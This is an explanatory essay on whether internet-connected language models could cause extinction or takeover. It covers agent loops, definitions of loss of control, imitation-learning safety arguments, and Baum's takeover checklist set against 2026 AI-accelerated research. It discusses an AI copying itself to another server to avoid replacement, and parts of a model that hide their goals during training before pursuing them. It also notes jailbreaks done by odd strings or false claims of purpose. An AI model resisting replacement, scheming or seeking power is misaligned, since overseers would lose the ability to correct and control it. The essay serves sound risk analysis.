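# Can a Text Generator Connected to the Internet Threaten Human Existence? The Arguments and the Evidence

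## What a text generator is, and how it acts through the internet

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces a continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about whether such systems could one day kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity. A common reply to the worry is that a program that only writes text can do no more harm, even with an internet connection, than a motivated human at a keyboard. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how developers build these models and how text can affect the world. It also requires care with terms such as "takeover" and "loss of control", which different people use for different events.

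### Predicting the next word

Training starts with an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Software feeds the network a passage, and the network gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where "deserved" or "expected" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text. It works out which of the network's numbers, called weights, contributed to the error, and adjusts them so that the correct token would get a higher probability next time.

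The same network generates text, but with its weights fixed. A column in Communications of the ACM describes the cycle for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had 175 billion weights in 96 layers. The network returns a list of probable next words, separate software picks one according to the probabilities, and the chosen word goes onto the end of the prompt. Then the cycle repeats.

A model at this stage only continues text, which makes it awkward to use. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* gives an example in which someone asked the untuned GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, who was president in 1880 and told it to answer in iambic pentameter. GPT-2 produced a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor who buried the old question among some old documents. The story is a passable continuation of a stray line of text, but it is useless as an answer.

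Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* disputes the common description of today's systems as "just predicting the next word" by comparing them to people. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, yet a monk can use his to take a vow of celibacy. A child learns addition partly because it predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", yet an adult doing a sum has no sense of predicting anything. The comparison distinguishes the task used to train a network from what the network can do afterwards, but it doesn't establish what goes on inside any particular model.

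### Training on results

Next-word prediction is only the first stage of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from doing what a user asks. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and added three steps. First, the contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. Next, the contractors ranked competing outputs from the model, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model produced answers, the second network scored them, and the training program adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is called reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the output of a small model trained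 this way to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The target there was still a human opinion about a piece of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed most of that in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a model fresh from next-word training and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. They rewarded correct final answers and a simple layout, and put no constraint on the reasoning in between. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training program compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

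advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A single success among 16 would get about +3.9, so it would have a larger effect on the weights. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, describes several methods that avoid this problem by filtering out such questions or picking tasks of a suitable difficulty.

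During this training, the experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. When the researchers took the most common of its several answers to each problem, it scored 86.7%, well above the average human entrant. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although this training included no worked solutions. DeepSeek said it left them out because a model that copies human reasoning can get no better than the examples it copies. The experiment supports that claim for problems a program can mark. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion or political judgment, which no such program can mark, and the model had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing before the experiment began.

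### From text to action

On its own, a language model can only write text, but a small amount of ordinary software can let it act. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, describes the usual design as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes a thought, which is reasoning about what to do next, and then an action, which is a command in an agreed format. The software runs the command and adds the result, the observation, to the text that the model reads before it continues. The pattern comes from *ReAct* (2022), in which a thought differs from an action because it has no effect on the outside world and so produces no observation. A language model running in a loop like this is called an agent.

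In a harmless case, an office worker might type, "Book a room for six people on Thursday at ten." The software sends the model this request and a list of available commands, including one for searching the office calendar and one for making a booking.

In the first turn, the model writes that it needs to know which rooms are free, followed by a command such as `find_rooms(day="Thursday", time="10:00", seats=6)`. The command is only text until the software recognises its format and sends the query to the calendar server. The software then pastes the server's reply, that Birch and Cedar are free, below the command.

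The text now includes that reply, and in the second turn the model continues it by writing `book_room("Birch", "Thursday", "10:00")`. The server returns an error because a colleague booked Birch a few seconds earlier. The software adds the error message to the text too.

In the third turn, the model writes that Birch is no longer available and Cedar is suitable, and gives the command to book Cedar. This time the server returns a confirmation number, so the six people have a room for Thursday. The model then writes a short message to the office worker, which the software treats as the signal to stop. The calendar server handles each request just as it would handle a click from a human. The switch to Cedar distinguishes an agent from a fixed script, because nobody had written an instruction for what to do if Birch became unavailable.

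Developers now apply reinforcement learning to whole episodes like this one. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) gives a typical formal version. An episode is a sequence of actions and observations that ends with a final answer. The agent receives one reward that depends on whether the answer is correct, and training aims to maximize the average reward. For the office agent, the reward could be 1 if the calendar ends up showing a suitable room at ten on Thursday and 0 otherwise, however the agent got there. Some developers also reward good intermediate steps. Practice tasks vary widely. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent Chinese model, describes training on more than 150 kinds of simulated online service and on separate software tasks in which the model reads logs, runs tests, edits files and submits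 repairs. *SENTINEL* adds web browsing, device control and online shopping.

The same loop works with tools other than a calendar. An agent with a command line can write programs and run them, including on rented servers in another country. It can write to people through an email or social media account and phone them through a voice service. A payment card or cryptocurrency wallet lets it buy goods, computing time and other people's services. Couriers, electricians and freelance programmers regularly take work from clients they never meet, so an agent that can send messages and pay can hire them, which gives it some access to physical labour. Many of these services require identity documents or a verified account, so an agent's reach depends a good deal on what its users have already set up for it.

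Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguish a system's affordances from its permissions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Affordances are the resources and openings through which the system can affect the world, and permissions are what it has authority to do with them. The office agent's access to the calendar is an affordance. A rule that it may book free rooms but may not cancel other people's meetings is a permission. They advise giving a system the fewest permissions its task requires.

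More than a billion people now use AI systems. The best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams.

### Extinction, catastrophe and takeover

Discussions of the threat conflate three outcomes that require different evidence. Extinction means that every human being dies, including people on remote islands and in submarines. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, such as billions of people living on under an arrangement they can never change. An ordinary catastrophe is one the world can recover from, even if it is as large as the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people.

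Takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. A complete takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe even if nobody is killed. Extinction could happen without a takeover, because a person might use an AI system to make a weapon that kills everyone, including the user. Evidence that an attack could kill a billion people does not establish that one could kill the last thousand. Takeover might also remain possible even if killing every human were shown to be nearly impossible.

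Stix and colleagues use different categories. They charted 12 scenarios from the literature by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop, and they divide the results into three groups. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is extinction. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, so a takeover with no deaths has no clear place on the chart.

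### What would make the threat tangible

Sceptics often complain, with some reason, that the threat is intangible. A threat is tangible here if someone can state how the AI system would lead to the harm and other people can test the steps. Such an account is called a threat model, and it names an actor, the actor's abilities and the steps from there to a harm. For example, a criminal gang might use an agent to break into a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom, and patients might die during the delay. Researchers can build a copy of a hospital network and see whether the agent gets in. The claim that "a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way" might be true, but it includes no steps that researchers can test.

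The gang's attack is misuse, which is harm that someone intentionally causes with an AI system. The natural measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the AI system than with the tools they already had. 80,000 Hours' 2023 post *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* says in passing that Microsoft's chatbot could give out some harmful information, but only what a user could easily find online. That was a judgment about one early chatbot. A researcher can test such a claim by giving one group of people the chatbot and a web browser, giving another group only the browser, and comparing their results.

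Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The two categories can overlap, for instance if someone instructs an agent to evade shutdown and then cannot stop it. Official definitions of loss of control vary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That loss could be temporary. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, applies the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. This might include an office agent that cancels someone's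 meeting by mistake, unless the bill's closing words about harm to humanity apply to everything the definition lists.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a further distinction, between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand over more and more decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to step in. In active loss of control, a system behaves in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. The review covers only active cases that involve seeking power. The theory behind those cases is instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

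Uuk and colleagues also use three kinds of validity to judge whether a test counts as evidence about a threat. In an experiment, for example, an agent might learn that a newer model will replace it and copy itself to another server. Construct validity is whether the experiment measures what its designers think it does. The agent may have been trying to stay in operation, or it may have been following a strong hint in its instructions. Content validity is how much of the relevant ability the experiment covers. Surviving on the open internet involves paying for the server every month as well as copying a file. External validity is whether the same thing would happen outside the laboratory, with real accounts and people watching. They argue that responsible researchers may never be able to reach high external validity for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test of whether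 an agent can escape would have to let it try to escape.

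## The claim that a language model can do no more harm than a motivated human

A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the economist Noah Smith argued in his Noahpinion post *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) that a language model can cause no more harm than a motivated human. He listed ways humanity might die out fairly quickly, such as nuclear war, biological weapons, mass suicide and killer robots, and asked how a chatbot could cause any of them. He found only two ways, and both depended on people acting. A chatbot could teach someone to make a weapon or persuade people to destroy themselves.

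Neither worried Smith much. He argued that a chatbot that taught the right method for making a weapon must have got it from the web, a book or a scientific paper, so a determined literature search would turn up the same method. A chatbot might help terrorists find it twice as fast, but he thought this would make no difference to humanity's survival. Cults, despots and internet trolls already persuade people to do terrible things, and Smith argued that if the safeguards on our worst weapons can't withstand that, they will fail at some point with or without a chatbot. He added that a murderous chatbot would have to make ending the world one of its first requests, because a few smaller ones, such as telling people to cut off a leg, would put everyone on guard.

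He dismissed nuclear launch systems and robots more quickly, arguing that it would be very foolish to let a chatbot's text decide a launch and that robots do not act by reading text. He overlooked that software can turn a model's text into commands for a robot, just as it turns the office agent's text into a room booking.

Three years later Smith changed his mind about part of this. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, February 2026), he wrote that he would still have been right if he had said "chatbots" instead of "LLMs" (large language models). A chatbot is only one way to use a language model. Code is also a language, and he thinks it is an easier one to learn because a computer can check whether a program works. Models now write and run programs with little human help. He worries that AI will soon write the software in tractors, harvesters and food factories, and could disable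 that software when few people remember how to repair it. His worst fear is that a terrorist could get a model to design lethal viruses and hack into automated laboratories to produce them. He doesn't know whether this is possible. It would require laboratories that run without people and a model that can design a working virus in simulation.

He still thinks a robot uprising is unlikely any time soon, because a system that eliminated people would have to run its own mines, chip factories, data centres and robot factories, and robotics is too crude for that. He also expects several companies' systems to compete, so if one sabotaged the world's harvesters, people could probably use another to repair them.

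Smith's original argument makes three claims, any of which could be wrong on its own. The first is that a model knows only what people have written down. The second is that a model that learned by imitating people can't be better than they are at anything. The third is that a program can't do anything physical.

### What people have already written

Even if every fact in a model came from a published source, no human has read all those sources. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, points out that making and spreading a new virus takes knowledge from several fields, which no one person has. A literature search also doesn't help the searcher use the results. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares a model to technical support in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), because it can take a beginner through a long procedure and help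 when a step goes wrong. He says that Google never supplied all the practical know-how for a biological weapon. Whether a model's help is enough for a beginner to succeed is a question for controlled trials.

Models have also produced knowledge that nobody had published. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, or "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof settled a question that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, and that a computer checked it. The credit is in dispute. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the possibility that the system used data from two mathematicians who were working on a similar breakthrough, and OpenAI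 denies having seen their work. Either way, a literature search would not have turned up the proof, so it is false that models can supply only published knowledge.

### Why a perfect imitator would probably be safe

The skill claim has a much better defence. An imitation learner is a program that learns to predict what a human would do next and then does it. A language model that has only been trained to predict the next word is close to one. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitation learner would be very unlikely to take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction.

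The basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who gained it would let everyone die. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human. Training makes an imitation learner harder to tell apart from the people it copies, so better training should make this outcome less likely. Most worries about AI, by contrast, get worse as the system gets better at its task.

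Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous anyway. Several concern a part of the network that might develop its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, argued that a model able to simulate human planning must contain an ability to plan, and that a planner will find that controlling people helps with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict a factory manager's next email, a model may have to work out what the manager would plan, but the plan only affects which words the model predicts. They add that the model needs to simulate human planning, which they describe as "a bit lazy".

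Yudkowsky had earlier argued that a good predictor must choose what to think about, and that the part making those choices might seek the whole world's resources to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation around it. They argue that the simplest account of what those choices do covers only their effects up to the point when the prediction is produced, so the part would have no reason to consider their effects on the rest of the world.

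Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that part of a model might predict well during training only to protect itself, then pursue its own goals once people start using the model. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this part only approves the work of another part that does the imitating, so a constant "yes" would work equally well. They argue that training should gradually remove the scheming part, since it keeps adjusting weights to improve the predictions. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers design the network.

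The remaining three arguments are that a model might misinterpret its data. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn "do this in the best possible way" because it is a simpler pattern than "do this as a human would". But a system intelligent enough to take over the world should be able to tell the two apart, and its training data would contain no examples of anyone taking over the world to be sure of finishing a task. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its own text as a story about a superintelligent machine and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author of such a story doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation wouldn't contain a working plan. Paul Christiano argued that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings in some other world are producing its data and will slip in a harmful "mistake"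 at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that the same explanation without the beings is simpler, so a good predictor would favor it.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed with its conclusion but disputed the first step of its argument. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is little evidence of what people would do if they could. Another commenter replied that most people stop wanting more long before that point, and that someone with $10 million has little reason to risk it for $10 trillion. The first commenter said he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take the $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. His argument about takeover is the stronger one. Although very few people would want everyone dead, many have wanted to rule, and a model that imitated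 them would be safe mainly because it lacked the power to do so.

### The mathematics of a close copy

A simple bound makes the argument more exact. Let P(A) be the probability that a human does something of type A during a task, and Q(A) the probability that the model does. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap for any A at all:

distance = maximum over all A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

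Suppose the distance is at most ε, and let A be "commits a catastrophic act". Then:

Q(catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe) + ε

The result follows directly from the definition, which a larger gap would contradict. If a human would commit the act with a probability of one in a billion and ε is one in a thousand, the model's probability is at most slightly more than one in a thousand. This is correct but not very comforting, because ε is a million times larger than the human's probability. To guarantee that the model's probability is below one in a million, a developer would need an ε smaller than that, which ordinary testing could not measure.

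The distance must also be measured over the whole task. If it is at most one in a million for each word, it could reach 1% over 10,000 words. Mistakes can accumulate even faster. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews an older result in which an imitator with an error rate of ε per action, measured in situations the human would reach, can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T actions. One mistake can take the imitator into a situation the human never reached, where nothing it learned applies and every later action may be wrong too. With the same figures, a 1% chance of a first mistake multiplied by 10,000 actions gives an average of at most 100 mistakes.

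Their solution is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps many possible models of the human, takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and otherwise hands the decision to the human. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the human in charge, its probability stays under a limit with the imitator in charge. In a toy example, the imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked her for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and in 20 runs no client left. The full method takes far too much computation, and developers don't train today's leading language models this way.

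### Training on results breaks the premise

Besides training models to imitate people, developers now train them on results, which is how DeepSeek's model passed the average human contestant. Cohen and Hutter say their argument does not cover such systems. They contrast imitators with agents "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and think that such an agent could plausibly make human extinction likely if it were sufficiently competent and planned over the long term.

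Developers have tried to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier, imitative version. The usual penalty is KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of producing an output and the old model's, averaged over the new model's outputs. If the old model did something with probability p and the new one always does it, the penalty is ln(1/p). A total allowance of 10 therefore lets training turn a behaviour that the old model showed in about one in 22,000 conversations into one that the new model shows every time.

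Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when a model imitates humans in an unfamiliar situation, its training data doesn't settle what a human would do. The model therefore has to give some probability to things no human would do, especially simple ones, and reinforcement learning can find and amplify them. The paper proves this for an idealised predictor that nobody could build, and in the proof more training data reduces the problem extremely slowly.

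The team also ran a small experiment in which a language model, Mixtral, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. Training rewarded the teacher for how positive the student's replies were, with an allowance of 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. With the larger allowance, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and blank turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons. The silent teacher was harmless, and Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. Still, the experiment illustrates how a model can stay close to an imitator by the usual measure while behaving unlike any human teacher.

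They also prove a result about total variation distance, the measure in the simple bound. If developers used it to limit how far training could move a model from the original, training would make only the highest-reward actions more likely, even if the original were a perfect copy of a trustworthy human. The bound would still hold, but ε would measure a different kind of departure from human behavior. A poor imitator's errors are scattered, and most are merely silly. Training on reward would instead add the whole of ε to the probability of the best-scoring action, even if that action were catastrophic.

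Training on results may not remove everything a model learned from people. Amodei writes that models pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the text they first learn from, and that later training is believed mostly to select among them. That gives some reason to expect today's agents to have roughly human motivations, although he notes that the text includes plenty of fiction about AI systems rebelling against humanity. It gives no reason to expect them to have only human skill. The claim that models are limited to human skill holds for those trained only to imitate people, but fails wherever developers can reward success directly.

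### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

Suppose that no single copy of a model can do more than one motivated human. A developer can still run many copies. For the Navier–Stokes proof, Smithsonian Magazine reports, around 10,000 agents worked largely on their own for 88 hours. If an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's, and a person works 2,000 hours a year, the sum is:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 hours

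880,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = 440 working years

The estimate depends heavily on how much an agent-hour is worth. Agents may repeat one another's dead ends, and 10,000 copies of one model probably have less varied ideas than 10,000 mathematicians. If an agent-hour is worth a tenth of a person-hour, the run amounts to 44 years of human work. If it is worth a hundredth, the agents still did a little over four years of work in less than four days. An agent-hour could also be worth more than a person-hour, since the agents solved a problem that mathematicians had worked on for far longer than four days.

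OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Each million dollars works out to about $1.14 per agent-hour. The company began the effort on September 1 and announced the proof a week later. An organisation would need months just to hire 10,000 human experts, and would have to pay them considerably more.

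Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well. The agents needed no materials, and a computer could check their proof. But a virus takes as long to grow for 10,000 agents as for one. Amodei, who expects powerful AI to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, accepts that the physical world may limit it. The argument from numbers and speed therefore applies best to harms that people can do entirely at a computer, such as fraud and hacking, and to the planning stages of other harms.

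Running many copies of a model also weakens the simple bound, because together they complete more tasks. If each task carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic act, the chance of at least one such act in 10,000 tasks is up to 1%. At a million tasks the upper bound reaches 100%, so any level of risk is consistent with it.

### Cheap labour that asks no questions

Carlini, who wrote his essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, bases his argument on cost. His main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal researches one person and writes a message that seems to come from their bank, boss or friend. It works better than mass spam, but it takes a human hours or days per victim, so it pays only against valuable targets. Suppose the research costs $200 and one target in 50 falls for the message. The criminal has to take $10,000 from that person to break even.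 If a model does the same research for $2, the figure falls to $100, and almost anyone becomes worth attacking, even if the model's messages are no better than a skilled human's. Carlini says models became about 100 times cheaper in the three years before he wrote.

Besides costing money, human helpers can object. Someone who hires people for a crime or a surveillance campaign risks one of them refusing, going to the police or talking to a journalist, and each extra person adds to that risk. Carlini expects a model to do what its user asks. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but he thinks this protection is weak, partly because users can trick models with odd strings of text or by lying about their purpose. A request to find a flaw in a program "so I can patch it" looks the same whether or not the user is telling the truth.

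This is good evidence that a model can do more total harm than a motivated human with the same budget. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because people can recover from a crime wave, even one of a million frauds. Carlini regards extinction as less likely than the harms he describes, and expects it to come later if it comes at all.

### People with both the motive and the skill

Amodei's argument works even if no language model can help a user do more harm than some motivated human could already do. He writes that mass murder takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur together. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a good career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who would like to do it usually lacks the skill and discipline. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the US biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks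 of 2001. Amodei fears that AI could give the loner a virologist's ability.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one person in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, one in 100,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated. Among 8 billion people, the expected number with both is:

8 billion × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.08

If AI gave the skill to everyone with the motive, the number of people able and willing to try would rise 100,000-fold, to 8,000, even though none of them could do anything that a trained virologist couldn't do already.

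The real increase would be smaller, partly for reasons Amodei himself gives in what he calls the best objection to his view. A biological attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience. If only one in a thousand of the 8,000 did, eight would remain. Amodei calls these obstacles "very flimsy protection", because motives change and organised terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have been patient. He is probably right that one attack would be enough, but his argument depends on how much skill a model can pass on.

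### Borrowing hands

A language model has no body, so the hands claim is literally true. But the mathematician Olle Häggström (2023), in *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, replied that an AI without robots has "an excellent alternative: humans". He thought the key ability was social manipulation. One of his examples was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. The case shows that a chatbot can strongly affect an intelligent adult, but Lemoine wasn't carrying out the chatbot's plan. Measurements of how well models persuade people are better evidence, and they have changed a great deal since 2023.

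An agent that can hire people may not need to manipulate anyone. In a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2022, an AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix them without telling them who the client is. The result is a microscopic factory that builds deadly machines. The hiring is much easier to believe than the factory, because nobody has built such a factory and designing one would probably take long experiments, however clever the designer was.

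Noahpinion argued in 2023 that if someone would release a plague for money, a human fanatic will eventually offer the money. That may be true, but a threat that comes sooner or from more directions leaves less time to prepare. Smith's 2026 argument is stronger. An AI system will need people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips for years to come, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop running. This makes it unlikely for now that machines will get rid of humanity and carry on without it. It doesn't rule out extinction, because a human attacker might not care what happens to the system, and a badly designed system might not plan that far ahead. It also doesn't rule out a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working.

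### What a motivated group of humans could do

The comparison with a motivated human is reassuring only if motivated humans can't destroy humanity. People who worry about AI sometimes reply that a well-funded, determined group might be able to, and that a system with the same abilities would be just as dangerous. The record of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is some evidence that such a group couldn't. The cult, which Amodei counts as a skilled organisation, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people.

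But the cult's record is a poor guide to what a larger group could do, because the need for secrecy and a shortage of willing experts limit any human conspiracy. Copies of a model that would cooperate with such a plan would ease both limits. The claim therefore holds up best for the chatbot of early 2023, which answered one person's questions and had no tools. Thousands of agents working together should be compared with a large, skilled and obedient organisation, and no such organisation has ever tried to kill everyone.

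## A 2024 checklist for AI takeover, compared with the models of 2026

Even a large, skilled and obedient organisation would need particular abilities to take power from the rest of humanity. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute listed the abilities that earlier writers had thought important and checked whether the language models of the time had them. Most of his evidence concerns GPT-4 and older models. He couldn't have chosen the items to suit today's agents, so the list is a fair way to measure how much has changed.

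### Seven characteristics and an equation

Baum's subject is what he calls a takeover catastrophe, which is a takeover that leads to enormous harm. The harm could be extinction, but he also counts a large fall in the human population or in living conditions. He took six abilities from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and added a seventh item about goals:

- **C1, intelligence amplification.** The system can increase its own abilities, for instance by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code.
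- **C2, strategizing.** It can plan towards distant goals in a complicated world where intelligent opponents are trying to stop it.
- **C3, social manipulation.** It can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception or threats.
- **C4, hacking.** It can find and use security flaws in computer systems.
- **C5, technology research.** It can develop new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance tools, and lead the work itself.
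- **C6, economic productivity.** It can earn money to buy resources, or run so much of the economy that people become unnecessary.
- **C7, dangerous goals.** It has goals that would lead it to take over and cause a catastrophe if it could.

He combined them in what he describes as a highly simplified model:

R = PT(C1…C6) × PK(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a particular AI system or group of systems. PT is the probability that they are able to take over. The brackets mean that PT depends on the first six characteristics, but Baum doesn't specify how because the abilities affect one another. Manipulation can help with hacking, for example by tricking an employee into revealing a password, and income can pay for all the other abilities. PK is the probability that a catastrophe follows if the systems are able to take over, and it depends on their goals. With invented values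 of 1% for PT and 20% for PK, R would be 0.2%. Baum thought the theory too uncertain to support actual estimates.

He considered two kinds of takeover. In a rapid takeover, one system improves itself until nobody can stop it. In a gradual takeover, people hand more and more of the economy to many connected systems because it is profitable, until they can no longer switch the systems off without wrecking what they depend on.

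Baum found some sign of all six abilities in the models of the time, but he judged the probability that they could take over to be low, "perhaps very low". They were weakest at planning, and he doubted that any system could take over without it. He wouldn't put the probability at zero, because the models might have abilities that nobody had noticed or that they were hiding, and because nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires.

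He was less sure about future models. Experts disagreed about whether models would keep improving with larger networks and more data, and he suspected that the approach had basic limits. He also cited a projection that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. He advised watching the listed abilities and considering stronger measures, such as halting research, if they grew. Until then he saw no case for anything as drastic as bombing data centres, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had said governments should be willing to do.

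### AI that helps to build AI

Baum's examples of self-improvement were modest. In one study, a model answered questions in mathematics and science, and training on those answers made it better at such questions. In another, models wrote a million programming problems with solutions and were trained on them. Each method improved a single skill, while people at large companies still did the work of developing better models. Baum wrote that it would be a much bigger concern if existing models did most of the leading-edge research on new ones.

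Models now write much of the code for that research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. But in October 2026 the company reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and a bigger organisational effort.

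Faster coding may not speed up research much. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting them. If AI made the coding instantaneous, the same work would take half a week, so the pace could at most double. The gain might be smaller, because experiments also need computing time.

A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, since improvements get harder to find and AI may be keeping the pace steady. But a measured index is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview.

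The strongest evidence for a speed-up concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

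METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping its competitors.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speedup in the researchers' own work. Suppose a company's models improve by two units a year, one from more computing power and one from better methods. If progress doubles to four units and computing power still supplies one, better methods must supply three, so the research has to go three times as fast.

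Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She compares this to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

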